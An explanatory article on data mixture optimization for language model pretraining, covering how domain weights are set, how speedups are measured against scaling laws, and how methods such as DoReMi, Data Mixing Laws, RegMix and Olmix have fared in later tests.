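# Data mixture optimization and its claimed training speedups

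## What a data mixture is and how a speedup from it is measured

Data mixture optimization is the practice of choosing how much of each kind of text a language model trains on. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The text comes from several domains, which are groups of documents that developers handle as one unit, usually because they share a source such as Wikipedia or GitHub. A training run has a limited number of tokens, so more code means less of something else. Developers long chose these proportions by judgement. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed ways to compute them and have reported that a model trained on a better mixture reaches the same performance with much less training.

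### Domain weights and the usual baselines

A data mixture over n domains is a list of n non-negative domain weights that sum to 1. Each weight is the share of training tokens that comes from its domain. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) formulates the search for the best weights as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, which looks for model parameters with a low loss under given domain weights. Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The outer problem is to find the domain weights whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out text. Evaluating each candidate mixture in the outer problem requires a full training run, so practical methods approximate the search.

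Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.00 is a perplexity of about 7.4, and a drop of 0.05 in loss lowers perplexity by about 5 percent.

Researchers measure a mixture's benefit relative to another mixture, mostly one with hand-set weights, the natural distribution or uniform sampling. Hand-set weights are the most familiar. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 domains into an 825 GiB corpus, mostly English, and gave more weight to the sources they thought better. One pass over the Pile includes three passes over Wikipedia but only one over Pile-CC, its filtered web text. The natural distribution requires no judgement of quality because each domain's share is proportional to its size. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same share, which would be 1/22 for the Pile. A temperature parameter, T, connects these last two rules. Each natural share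 is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. T = 1 gives the natural distribution, and a very large T approaches uniform sampling. Natural and uniform sampling take no compute to set and behave predictably, and Chen and colleagues still count them as strong baselines.

The three can differ widely, and even the hand-set weights of one corpus have more than one version. For *DoReMi*, an early method for computing mixtures, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) calculated the Pile's weights by splitting its text into 1,024-token examples, counting the examples in each domain, and multiplying each count by the number of passes that Gao and colleagues had set for that domain.

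| Domain | Natural distribution | Hand-set, by bytes | Hand-set, by 1,024-token examples | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web text) | 27.5% | 18.1% | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| PubMed Central | 10.9% | 14.4% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| GitHub | 11.5% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.5% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| Enron emails | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Wikipedia's share of the Pile is six times larger when measured by examples than by bytes. All six domains whose documents average under 4 KiB have larger shares by examples, probably because each short document counted as a whole example. Two papers can therefore both report a gain over "the Pile's default weights" but use different baselines.

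Choosing weights differs from document filtering, which keeps or drops individual documents by a quality score or rule. In a corpus of 900 web pages and 100 encyclopedia articles, all equally long, where half the web pages are spam, 45 percent of the training tokens are spam under the natural distribution. Raising the encyclopedia's weight from 10 to 30 percent lowers spam to 35 percent. The web portion is still half spam, because a domain weight applies equally to the good and bad pages of a domain. A filter that removes the 450 spam pages eliminates spam and also raises the encyclopedia's natural share to 18 percent, even if no one adjusts the weights.

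Both operations have the drawback of repeating documents. In a run of 1,000 documents, a 30 percent weight on encyclopedia articles means three passes over each one, and filtering means 1.8 passes over everything that remains.

### Two ways to count the gain

The speedup from a new data mixture is the number of training steps a baseline run needs to reach a given score, divided by the number a model of the same size needs with the new mixture. A step is one update on a batch of fixed size. If the baseline run takes 200,000 steps and the model on the new mixture reaches the baseline's final score after 100,000, the speedup is 2.

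The compute-equivalent gain instead uses the new model's final score as the target. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare different kinds of improvements on one scale. The comparison uses two training runs with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute at which the unimproved recipe would match the improved one. Each recipe must use the best model size for its compute budget, a condition that speedup measurements at one fixed size do not meet.

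Whether these two numbers agree, and whether either one holds at another scale, depends on how the mixture changes the loss. The standard formula for working this out comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data. Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is approximately C = 6ND floating-point operations: a forward pass costs about two operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass costs twice as much again.

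### When each token is worth m tokens

Suppose the new mixture makes every token as useful as m tokens of the old one. Then mD replaces D in the formula:

L_new(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β = L(N, mD)

At the same model size, the new mixture needs D/m tokens to reach the loss the baseline reaches with D tokens. Its compute is 6N(D/m) = C/m, and this reduction doesn't depend on the constants or the scale. The reduction is the same if model size is optimized separately for each recipe, because every baseline run (N, D), including the one that uses the least compute, has a counterpart (N, D/m) that reaches the same loss with 1/m of the compute. In this case, speedup and compute-equivalent gain both equal m.

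In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) build a formula on this idea. They give a dataset a quality Q between 0 and 1 and treat its D tokens as D·g(Q) effective tokens, where g rises with Q. They tested the formula on translation and language modeling, with three data volumes and seven levels of injected noise, and found that loss changed predictably with Q. This is decent evidence that the formula works for corrupted text, but weaker evidence that it works for mixtures, because moving weight from patents to web pages is very different from adding noise.

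Another reason to expect m to shrink in long runs is that raising the weight of a small domain means repeating its data more, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) models repeated tokens as having diminishing value. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Wikipedia a weight of only 1 percent, but their 1.4-trillion-token run went through it 3.4 times. A run with ten times as many tokens and the same weight would go through it 34 times.

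### When the loss drops by a constant

Now suppose that at a given model size the new mixture lowers the loss by a fixed amount δ, however long the run. To match a baseline trained on D tokens, it needs D_new tokens, where

B/D_new^β − δ = B/D^β

Solving for the ratio gives the speedup:

D/D_new = (1 + δD^β/B)^(1/β)

The speedup grows with D. With δ = 0.05 and the constants above, the data penalty B/D^β is 0.337 at 105 billion tokens, the length of the Pile runs in *DoReMi*. The new mixture reaches the same loss with a penalty of 0.387, so the speedup is (0.387/0.337)^(1/0.28), or about 1.6. At 1 trillion tokens the penalty is 0.179, and the same calculation gives about 2.4. The mixture lowers the loss by 0.05 in both cases, but the loss curve is flatter at 1 trillion tokens, so the same reduction gives a larger speedup.

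A speedup measured at one point may therefore not hold at another, and it no longer equals the compute-equivalent gain. With model size still fixed, the baseline would need 1.8 times as many tokens to catch up at 105 billion tokens, and 3.2 times as many at 1 trillion.

How far do these figures depend on the constants? Quite a lot, as it turns out. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot and found that the reported formula fits them badly. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Here is the same drop of 0.05 under each set of values:

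| Constants | Speedup, 105 billion tokens | Speedup, 1 trillion tokens | Baseline growth to catch up, 105 billion | Baseline growth to catch up, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Published, β unrounded | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Refitted | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 11 |

The refit strengthens the point about scale but undermines confidence in the exact numbers. Under the refitted constants, the data penalty falls below 0.05 at about 4 trillion tokens. Past that length, no amount of baseline text would close the gap at that model size, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. The numbers also warrant caution because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated in compute.

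In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. At fixed model size, the speedup is the value of f at the baseline's actual budget, and the catch-up factor is its value at the larger budget the baseline would need. The two are equal if f is constant, but it is not always constant. They found the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They ran no comparable experiment on datasets.

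It is still unclear which case describes real mixtures. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) includes an "additive" constant-drop law, in which the mixture changes only a term that does not depend on N or D. With model size and token count fixed, the law's test errors were between 0.12 and 0.19 percent on Wikipedia, GitHub, StackExchange and a collection of old books. These errors are small, but a test at one N and one D cannot show that the drop stays constant as N and D grow.

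The mixture might also change the slope of the curve. A 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organization, describes an efficiency gain as a leftward shift of the line relating compute to capability, and notes that the gain varies with scale if the old and new lines are not parallel. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) found a change in slope, but it was sensitive to how fast the added text grew. The experiment used StackExchange as the target domain and added text from six other domains, in an amount that grew as a power of the number of StackExchange tokens. With an exponent of 1.25, the mixture scaled better than either dataset alone, but with 0.75 or 1.75 the improvement was not noticeable. Fixed domain weights correspond to an exponent of 1, which is between the 0.75 and 1.25 settings.

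### The cost of the search

Finding a mixture takes compute too, usually for training small proxy models. Let m be the speedup and s the search cost as a fraction of the baseline run. Reaching the baseline's score then costs

1/m + s

of the baseline run, and the net speedup is 1 divided by that sum. The search pays for itself only if s is smaller than 1 − 1/m. In *DoReMi* the search cost 8 percent of the main run, so its reported speedup of 2.6 comes to 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 of the baseline's compute, a net speedup of about 2.2. An 8 percent search hardly dents a gain of that size. It would almost cancel a speedup of 1.1, where the total is 0.99.

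This counts the whole search against one model. A developer who reuses the weights for several models can divide s among them, provided the weights still suit each one. If the target run is longer and the proxy runs stay the same length, s is also a smaller fraction.

### Other choices that move the number

A measured speedup depends most obviously on the baseline. A method that easily beats poorly chosen hand-set weights may gain little over the natural distribution, so speedups over different baselines are not comparable. Multiplying a mixture's speedup by the gains from other improvements is also risky. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes to model design and training, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate estimates gave 21.7-fold.

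Changing the mixture changes the training loss by itself. A model trained on easy, repetitive text shows a low loss whether or not it has learned much. Researchers therefore need a fixed held-out set, and they have to decide how to weight its domains. An unweighted average over the Pile's domains counts the Enron emails as heavily as Pile-CC, which is far larger. Scores on question-answering or mathematics tests avoid this weighting problem, but the measured speedup can depend heavily on the test. For one model that its developers had trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text, Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks.

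The speedup implied by a drop in loss depends on how model size is chosen, even when the drop is the same for every model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^21 operations. With the published constants, a loss drop of 0.05 is a 1.6× speedup if model size is fixed at 8 billion parameters. If both recipes use the best model size for each compute budget, the same drop at the same compute is a 1.9× speedup.

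Length of training also matters because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) over the course of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found noticeably worse results when they planned that decline for a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one. A speedup measured in the middle of a long run has the same problem. At step 100,000 of 200,000, the new-mixture model still has a high learning rate, and a run planned to stop there would probably have done better.

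## 2023: DoReMi, its 2.6-fold speedup and later tests of it

The 2.6-fold speedup in the search-cost example comes from DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford developed in 2023. Some developers had already tuned domain weights against benchmark scores, which can take thousands of training runs. DoReMi sets the weights using two small training runs and no benchmark scores.

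### How DoReMi computes the weights

DoReMi aims to train a model that does well on every domain, so it gives more weight to domains where a small proxy model has high excess loss. Excess loss is the proxy's loss on a domain minus the loss of a reference model trained beforehand. When it is high, the reference model has learned something that the proxy has not. Low excess loss means that either the proxy already predicts the domain well or the text is too noisy for both models. DoReMi doesn't use raw loss because some text is hard to predict even for a perfect model, and weighting domains by raw loss would mostly favor noisy text.

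The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, the reference weights.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size from scratch, and adjust the domain weights at every training step.
3. Average those domain weights over the whole proxy run.
4. Train the target model on the averaged weights. The proxy itself has no further use.

The second step is an approximate solution to a minimax problem:

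min over θ, max over α, of Σ αᵢ · [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)]

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, αᵢ for the weight of domain i and Lᵢ for the loss on that domain. For a fixed proxy, the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss. DoReMi moves in that direction gradually. At each step it draws a batch with equal shares from all domains and computes an average excess loss λᵢ for each one, counting negative values as zero. Then it updates the weights:

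αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(ηλᵢ)

Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1. The algorithm then divides the weights by their sum so that they add to 1 again, and mixes in 0.1 percent of uniform weights to keep every domain's weight above zero. Finally, the proxy takes an ordinary training step, with each domain's loss multiplied by its weight.

Suppose three domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The exponentials are 1.65, 1.11 and 1, which sum to 3.75. The new weights are about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, and smoothing barely changes them. If the excess losses stayed the same, the first domain would have 98 percent of the weight after ten updates. Normally they change, because the extra weight makes the proxy learn the first domain faster.

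DoReMi sets negative excess losses to zero token by token, before averaging. If the proxy does better than the reference model on half of a domain's tokens and worse by the same amount on the other half, the domain's average excess loss is zero, but its λ is positive and raises its weight.

Both parts of the excess loss matter. In a test with 280-million-parameter models, average loss on the Pile was 2.32 with hand-set weights and 2.13 with DoReMi. Using only the proxy's loss, which favors the hardest domains, gave 2.62. Using only the reference model's loss, to favor the easiest domains, gave 4.18.

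### The Pile experiment

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues ran the search with 280-million-parameter models and used the resulting weights to train an 8-billion-parameter target model. The baseline was a model of the same size trained with the Pile's hand-set weights, which also served as the reference weights. Both models were trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. That is about 13 tokens per parameter, which was fairly short even by the standards of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 tokens per parameter for their 1.4-trillion-token run.

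The test consisted of five tasks in which the model had to generate the exact answer after seeing one example. Four were question-answering sets (TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions, WebQuestions and SQuADv2), and in the fifth, LAMBADA, the model had to supply a missing word. DoReMi raised average accuracy from 20.0 to 26.6 percent, a gain of 6.5 points. Accuracy improved on every task, including by 2.4 points on WebQuestions and 10.3 on TriviaQA. The 2.6-fold speedup comes from the DoReMi model reaching the baseline's final average at 75,000 steps.

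In a post announcing the method, Xie and colleagues wrote that a $10 million training run would now cost $3.8 million. The search would add 8 percent of the original $10 million, bringing the total to about $4.6 million, which matches the net speedup of 2.2 calculated earlier.

The new mixture was mostly web text. Pile-CC's share rose from 11 to 61 percent, while ArXiv's fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent and PubMed Central's from 10.7 to 0.5 percent. Loss still fell on all 22 domains, even those with much less data, such as ArXiv. In later tests for RegMix, a 2024 method, web text alone did about as well as DoReMi's weights.

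Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, and that very unpredictable ones also need few because an untrained model's guess is already close. More tokens can then go to the domains in between, and what the model learns there carries over to the others. They support this with a toy problem in which each domain is a probability distribution over three tokens and the model starts by guessing that all three are equally likely. The first domain always produces token 1, the second produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces all three equally often. By their error formula, 10 samples from each domain give expected squared errors of 0.006, 0.040 and 0.055. With 15, 15 and 0 samples, the errors are 0.003, 0.028 and 0. Every domain improves because the initial guess was already right for the third, so its samples could go to the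 other two.

So an improvement without a tradeoff is possible. This may not be what happened with ArXiv, though, because scientific papers are very different from random tokens. The gain on ArXiv would have to come from what the model learned on other text.

The drop in loss is also hard to reconcile with the 2.6-fold speedup. DoReMi lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss across the Pile's domains from 1.64 to 1.40, about as much as going from a 1-billion to an 8-billion-parameter baseline did (1.87 to 1.64). Under the scaling formula from the previous section, a drop of 0.24 at this model size and run length corresponds to a speedup of about 7-fold with the published constants and 9-fold with the refitted ones, about three times the speedup measured on the five tasks.

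The loss figures look odd, though. All 22 baseline losses lie between 1.58 and 1.71, but losses normally vary much more across text as different as the Pile's domains, which range from source code to film subtitles. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on another corpus and got losses of about 1.0 on GitHub and 2.8 on web text. The cause of the narrow range is unclear, but that narrowness is a good reason to rely on the accuracy-based 2.6-fold speedup rather than the losses.

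### How far the speedup moves within the paper

The 2.6-fold speedup applies to one combination of proxy and target models. In the table below, the search compute for the 150M and 1B proxies is estimated from parameter counts, and the net speedups are calculated from those estimates.

| Proxy size | Target size | Speedup | Search cost | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 8B | almost 2 | about 4% | about 1.8 |
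| 280M | 8B | 2.6 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 1B | 8B | almost 2 | about 25% | about 1.3 |
| Same as target | 280M to 1B | 4 on average | 200% | 0.4 |

The largest speedup came from using a reference and a proxy model as large as the target. Training those two models takes as much compute as two full runs, which brings the total to 2.25 times the baseline's compute. Xie and colleagues included this setting for analysis and point out that it saves no compute in practice.

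DoReMi tested proxy models of four sizes. The accuracy gains for the 8B model were 1.1 points with a 70M proxy, 2.5 with 150M, 6.5 with 280M and 2.3 with 1B, so the headline result is the best of the four by a wide margin. A developer who doesn't know the right proxy size in advance should probably expect a speedup closer to 2-fold.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger proxy did worse because the weight-update procedure works less well in larger models. The 1B proxy was a poor language model, with an average loss of 2.02 against 1.87 for an ordinary baseline of the same size. It also produced a very different mixture. Pile-CC got 12 percent instead of 61, and the largest share, 33 percent, went to OpenWebText2, another web domain. They suggest that there may be several local optima, which is plausible but would make the weights from any one search a fairly arbitrary pick among them.

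The gain was smaller on a second corpus, the GLaM dataset, where uniform weights served as both the baseline and the reference weights. After one round of DoReMi, the 8B model was about as accurate as the baseline, so there was little or no speedup. Xie and colleagues then repeated the search with the first round's weights as the new reference weights. The second round's weights produced a model that matched the accuracy of one trained with weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks, including some of the tasks in the test. This is impressive for a method that uses no benchmarks, though the second round doubles the compute needed for the search. A third round hardly changed the weights.

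### Tests by other groups

Xie and colleagues released a public PyTorch version of DoReMi, but note that it differs from the original in its tokenizer and in details of its architecture. An independent version exists for nanotron, Hugging Face's training library, and a model trained with it is available as *doremi-llama-2.5b-optimized-weights*. This 2.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the Pile for 70,000 steps, using domain weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy model. According to the developer's notes, it had a lower average test loss than a model trained on the natural distribution and did better on 15 of 22 domains. This matches the direction of the original result but does not reproduce its improvement on every domain. The developer reports no speedup figure, and adds that in earlier experiments DoReMi matched a mixture already known to be good but could not beat it.

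Most other tests use SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus with seven domains. Belenki and colleagues trained 1B models on 100 billion tokens of it, nearly as many as in the Pile experiment. Their ten benchmarks include the five tasks that Xie and colleagues used, which can be averaged separately.

| Mixture | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Accuracy, the original five tasks | Average perplexity (lower is better) |
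|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 37.0 | 16.5 | 8.45 |
| DoReMi | 36.4 | 16.1 | 8.16 |
| Uniform sampling | 35.9 | 15.1 | 8.08 |

DoReMi comes second on every measure, behind the natural distribution on accuracy and another baseline that requires no extra training on perplexity. Its speedup over the natural distribution in accuracy is therefore less than 1. The differences are small, however, and Belenki and colleagues used DoReMi weights that another group had computed with 124M proxy models. They caution that a different tokenizer could have led to different weights.

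*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It tests DoReMi and several other methods against uniform sampling on six combinations of SlimPajama domains, using 160-million-parameter models.

| Domains | Perplexity, uniform sampling | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
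| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl web text, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |

DoReMi won in three of the six settings, but those wins were under 2 percent of perplexity, while the two worst of its three losses were about 15 and 17 percent. All three losses came in settings that combine GitHub with web text, though six settings are too few to know whether that combination is the reason.

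The length of the search also affected the results. When Chen, Hu and colleagues limited the search to half of a full run, the worst loss in the table shrank from 6.9 points to 1.2, while the loss on all seven domains grew from 0.7 to 2.3. Xie and colleagues had found that the weights on the Pile changed rapidly over the first 50,000 steps and then settled. The final weights are an average over the whole run, so the unstable early phase counts for more in a shorter search.

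### Why it might fail

*Aioli*'s explanation is that DoReMi ignores how training on one domain helps another. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe mixing methods with a common equation, in which giving domain j a share pⱼ of the next stretch of training lowers the loss on domain i by an amount proportional to Aᵢⱼ · pⱼ. To lower the average loss, a method should raise the weight of domain j according to its total benefit across domains, which is the sum of Aᵢⱼ over all i. In DoReMi's version, Aᵢⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ. If web text also teaches the model facts that appear in Wikipedia, Wikipedia's excess loss falls and DoReMi lowers its weight, but DoReMi doesn't raise the weight of web text to reflect that benefit.

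To test this, they estimated the true values of A from extra training runs. How closely a method's values matched the true ones explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). This is decent support for the general idea, although the figure pools several methods. Their method, also called Aioli, estimates A during the target run and beat uniform sampling in all six settings, by 0.27 points on average.

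Online Data Mixing, a method from December 2023, makes it harder to blame cross-domain effects alone. It ignores those effects just as DoReMi does, but it uses no proxy model and adjusts the weights while the target model trains, drawing more batches from domains with high loss. On the Pile, a 1B model trained this way reached the final perplexity of the next best mixture in 19 percent fewer steps. The other mixtures used the hand-set weights and two sets of DoReMi weights.

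The *Aioli* comparison also has limits. The models were small and trained only briefly, on about 80 million tokens (0.5 per parameter) in the settings with two or three domains and 650 million (4 per parameter) with all seven. The metric favors the uniform-sampling baseline because it weights every domain equally, as uniform sampling does, whereas DoReMi aims to reduce the worst excess loss. Average perplexity is also an unreliable guide to usefulness. Among the 510M models of Belenki and colleagues, the rank correlation between average loss on SlimPajama's domains and downstream accuracy was only 0.28.

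Another possible cause is the reference model. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2024), in *DoGE: Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation*, criticized DoReMi for depending strongly on it. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) shows how strong this dependence can be. It tests DoReMi with three sets of reference weights: uniform, proportional to domain size, and the mixture of OLMo, an open language model. At the largest budget, 3 × 10^21 operations, loss on a set of mathematics problems was 1.46 with the OLMo weights, 1.47 with proportional weights and 2.42 with uniform ones. The uniform version did worse on all five test sets than the other two did with a fiftieth of the compute. These runs simulated the heavy repetition of small domains that a much longer run would involve, which probably made uniform weights look especially bad.

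This may account for part of the *Aioli* result, since Chen, Hu and colleagues trained their reference models with uniform sampling, while Xie and colleagues started from hand-set weights on the Pile. But it is a weak defense of DoReMi, because a method for finding a good mixture is less useful if it needs a decent one to begin with. A second round of search, which the GLaM experiment needed to get a good result, takes as much compute as the first.

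Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), who propose an alternative to DoReMi, wrote that developers still relied on judgement and trial runs to choose data mixtures because no learning-based method had proved reliable.

At ICML 2026, Orlovic, Tonin and Cevher presented Optimistic DoReMi in *Optimistic Online Learning for Data Mixture Optimization*. It changes only DoReMi's weight update, replacing the current excess loss with a linear prediction from the two most recent values. In the standard form of this technique, a domain whose excess loss has just fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 enters the update with 0.3, as if the trend will continue. This should dampen the swings in the weights, and Orlovic and colleagues report more stable and accurate mixtures than DoReMi's on both SlimPajama and the Pile. On SlimPajama, though, beating DoReMi does not by itself show a benefit over the two baselines that need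 no extra compute, because in the test by Belenki and colleagues one of the two did better than DoReMi on each measure.

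## 2024 to 2026: Predicting good mixtures from many small training runs

DoReMi's weights come from a single proxy run in which the mixture keeps changing. Several methods from 2024 onward instead train many small models, each on its own fixed mixture, and fit a formula that predicts loss from the domain weights. The formula can then rank mixtures that no one has trained on. These methods require more training runs than DoReMi, but they need no reference model, and their formulas can include the benefit that one domain brings to another, which DoReMi does not account for.

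### Data Mixing Laws

The formula with the best record so far comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, which first appeared in 2024. For a fixed model size and number of training steps, the loss on domain i is

L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

where r_j is the weight of domain j. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i, which is positive, scales the part that the mixture can change. The coefficient t_ij describes how training on domain j affects loss on domain i. A negative value means that domain j helps, and a positive value means that it hurts.

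Ye and colleagues found the exponential form empirically. They trained small models on five blends of GitHub code and web text. When they subtracted a constant from each domain's loss, the logarithm of the result fell linearly as that domain's share rose. They then tried four ways of extending the pattern to three domains, fitting each on 24 mixtures and testing it on 8 others. The formula above had test errors 4 to 8 percent as large as those from always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses. Another formula with more coefficients did about as well, so they kept the simpler one.

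Take two domains that don't affect each other, with r as the share of the first:

L₁ = 1 + 1.5 · exp(−1.2r)

L₂ = 2 + 1.5 · exp(−0.6(1 − r))

The average of the two losses is lowest where a little more weight on the first domain lowers L₁ by as much as it raises L₂. That happens at r ≈ 0.72, because the first domain's loss responds twice as strongly to its own data. The average loss there is 2.450, only 0.017 below the 2.467 of an even split, and any r between 0.6 and 0.85 comes within 0.006 of the minimum. The best r is more sensitive, and moves to 0.87 if the first domain also helps the second slightly, with a coefficient of −0.1.

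On the five broad domains of the Pile, most of these cross-domain coefficients were close to zero, but dialogue data helped with internet text, and code and mathematics data hurt prose.

Fitting the formula at full scale would require many full-scale runs. Ye and colleagues avoid this by combining it with two ordinary scaling laws:

1. Choose 20 mixtures and train models with 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each one, for 30,000 steps (30 billion tokens).
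2. For each mixture and model size, fit a power law to the loss over training steps and extrapolate it to 100,000 steps.
3. For each mixture, fit a power law across the four model sizes and extrapolate it to 1 billion parameters.
4. Fit the mixing law to the 20 predicted losses and find the mixture with the lowest prediction.

Ye and colleagues tested the procedure on RedPajama, an open corpus with seven domains, by training 1B-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and measuring loss on the Pile's validation set. The predicted losses were somewhat too low, but they ranked the tested mixtures correctly. The model trained on the optimized mixture matched the default mixture's final loss after 73 percent of the steps, a speedup of 1.37, measured while its learning rate was still falling. The headline speedup is about 1.5. It comes from extrapolating the baseline's loss curve to estimate that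 the baseline would need 48 percent more steps to match the new model's final loss.

Neither figure includes the compute used for the search. The 80 small runs took an estimated five to six times as much compute as the 1B target run, based on parameter and token counts. A developer who trained only that model would have used over six times the baseline's compute to save 27 percent of it. The same small runs can predict mixtures for bigger models, and if the speedup held for them, the search would break even on a target run about 20 times larger.

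The optimized mixture also had a lower loss than mixtures from DoReMi and DoGE. The comparison with DoReMi is somewhat uneven, because DoReMi does not use the validation set. In the *Aioli* tests, which fitted the law directly at small scale, the law's mixtures beat uniform sampling in four of six settings.

### RegMix and the web-text baseline

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) dropped the extrapolation in *RegMix*, which made the search take much less compute. They assume that mixtures rank in the same order at every model size and training length. If so, tiny models are enough, because the search only has to find the top-ranked mixture.

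RegMix trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. The mixtures were drawn at random around the natural distribution and ranged from nearly uniform to very lopsided. RegMix then fitted LightGBM, a standard program that combines many decision trees, to predict loss from the domain weights. The fitted model can score a million new mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. RegMix averages the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss, so the result depends less on the error in any single prediction.

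To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, all with new mixtures. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 97 percent, where 100 percent means an identical order. A plain linear regression reached 88 percent. With the total number of training tokens fixed, using more proxy models improved predictions more than training each one longer. For example, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

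They predict the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's web text. Across the 64 large models, this loss tracked benchmark scores better than the loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia. That suggests simply training on Pile-CC alone, which they also tested. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks for 1B models.

| Mixture | Average score | Estimated search compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Online Data Mixing | 45.0 | 0 |
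| The Pile's hand-set weights | 45.1 | 0 |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10^19 |
| Web text alone | 46.8 | 0 |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10^18 |

RegMix has the best average, 2.2 points above the hand-set weights, but training on web text alone gains 1.7 points, so the hand-set weights are a weak baseline for these benchmarks. They were also the baseline for DoReMi's 2.6-fold speedup, so much of that speedup may come from adding web text, which a developer could do without a search. Online Data Mixing does no better than the hand-set weights on these benchmarks, although it had earlier improved perplexity on the Pile.

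Only 17 of the Pile's 22 domains were still available without copyright problems, so Liu and colleagues rescaled the published DoReMi weights to sum to 1 over those 17. They did the same for Online Data Mixing, and acknowledge that both methods may have done worse as a result. A new DoReMi search on the 17 domains might have beaten web text alone.

Liu and colleagues also say that RegMix matches or exceeds DoReMi with 10 percent of the compute. That figure compares only the compute used to search for a mixture, shown in the table's last column. Training the 1B model takes the same compute with either mixture, and they report no training speedup for RegMix. In a larger test, they trained 7B models on up to 100 billion tokens, and RegMix beat the hand-set weights on most tasks, but those weights are again the weak baseline.

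### Olmix: which design choices matter

By 2026 several such methods existed, each with its own formula, proxy size and number of runs, and each with results showing a good fit. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared the options in *Olmix* while developing the training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of their tests divide a web corpus into 24 topics and train 1B-parameter target models on 100 billion tokens. They score each model on 52 tasks by the probability it gives to the correct answer.

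Chen, Murray and colleagues trained proxies and 1B models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. Proxies with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of only 73 percent with the 1B models, while those with 15 million or more had about 89 percent or better. They also inspected RegMix's public code and found that its "1M" models were closer to 15M, which would explain why RegMix seems to contradict this result.

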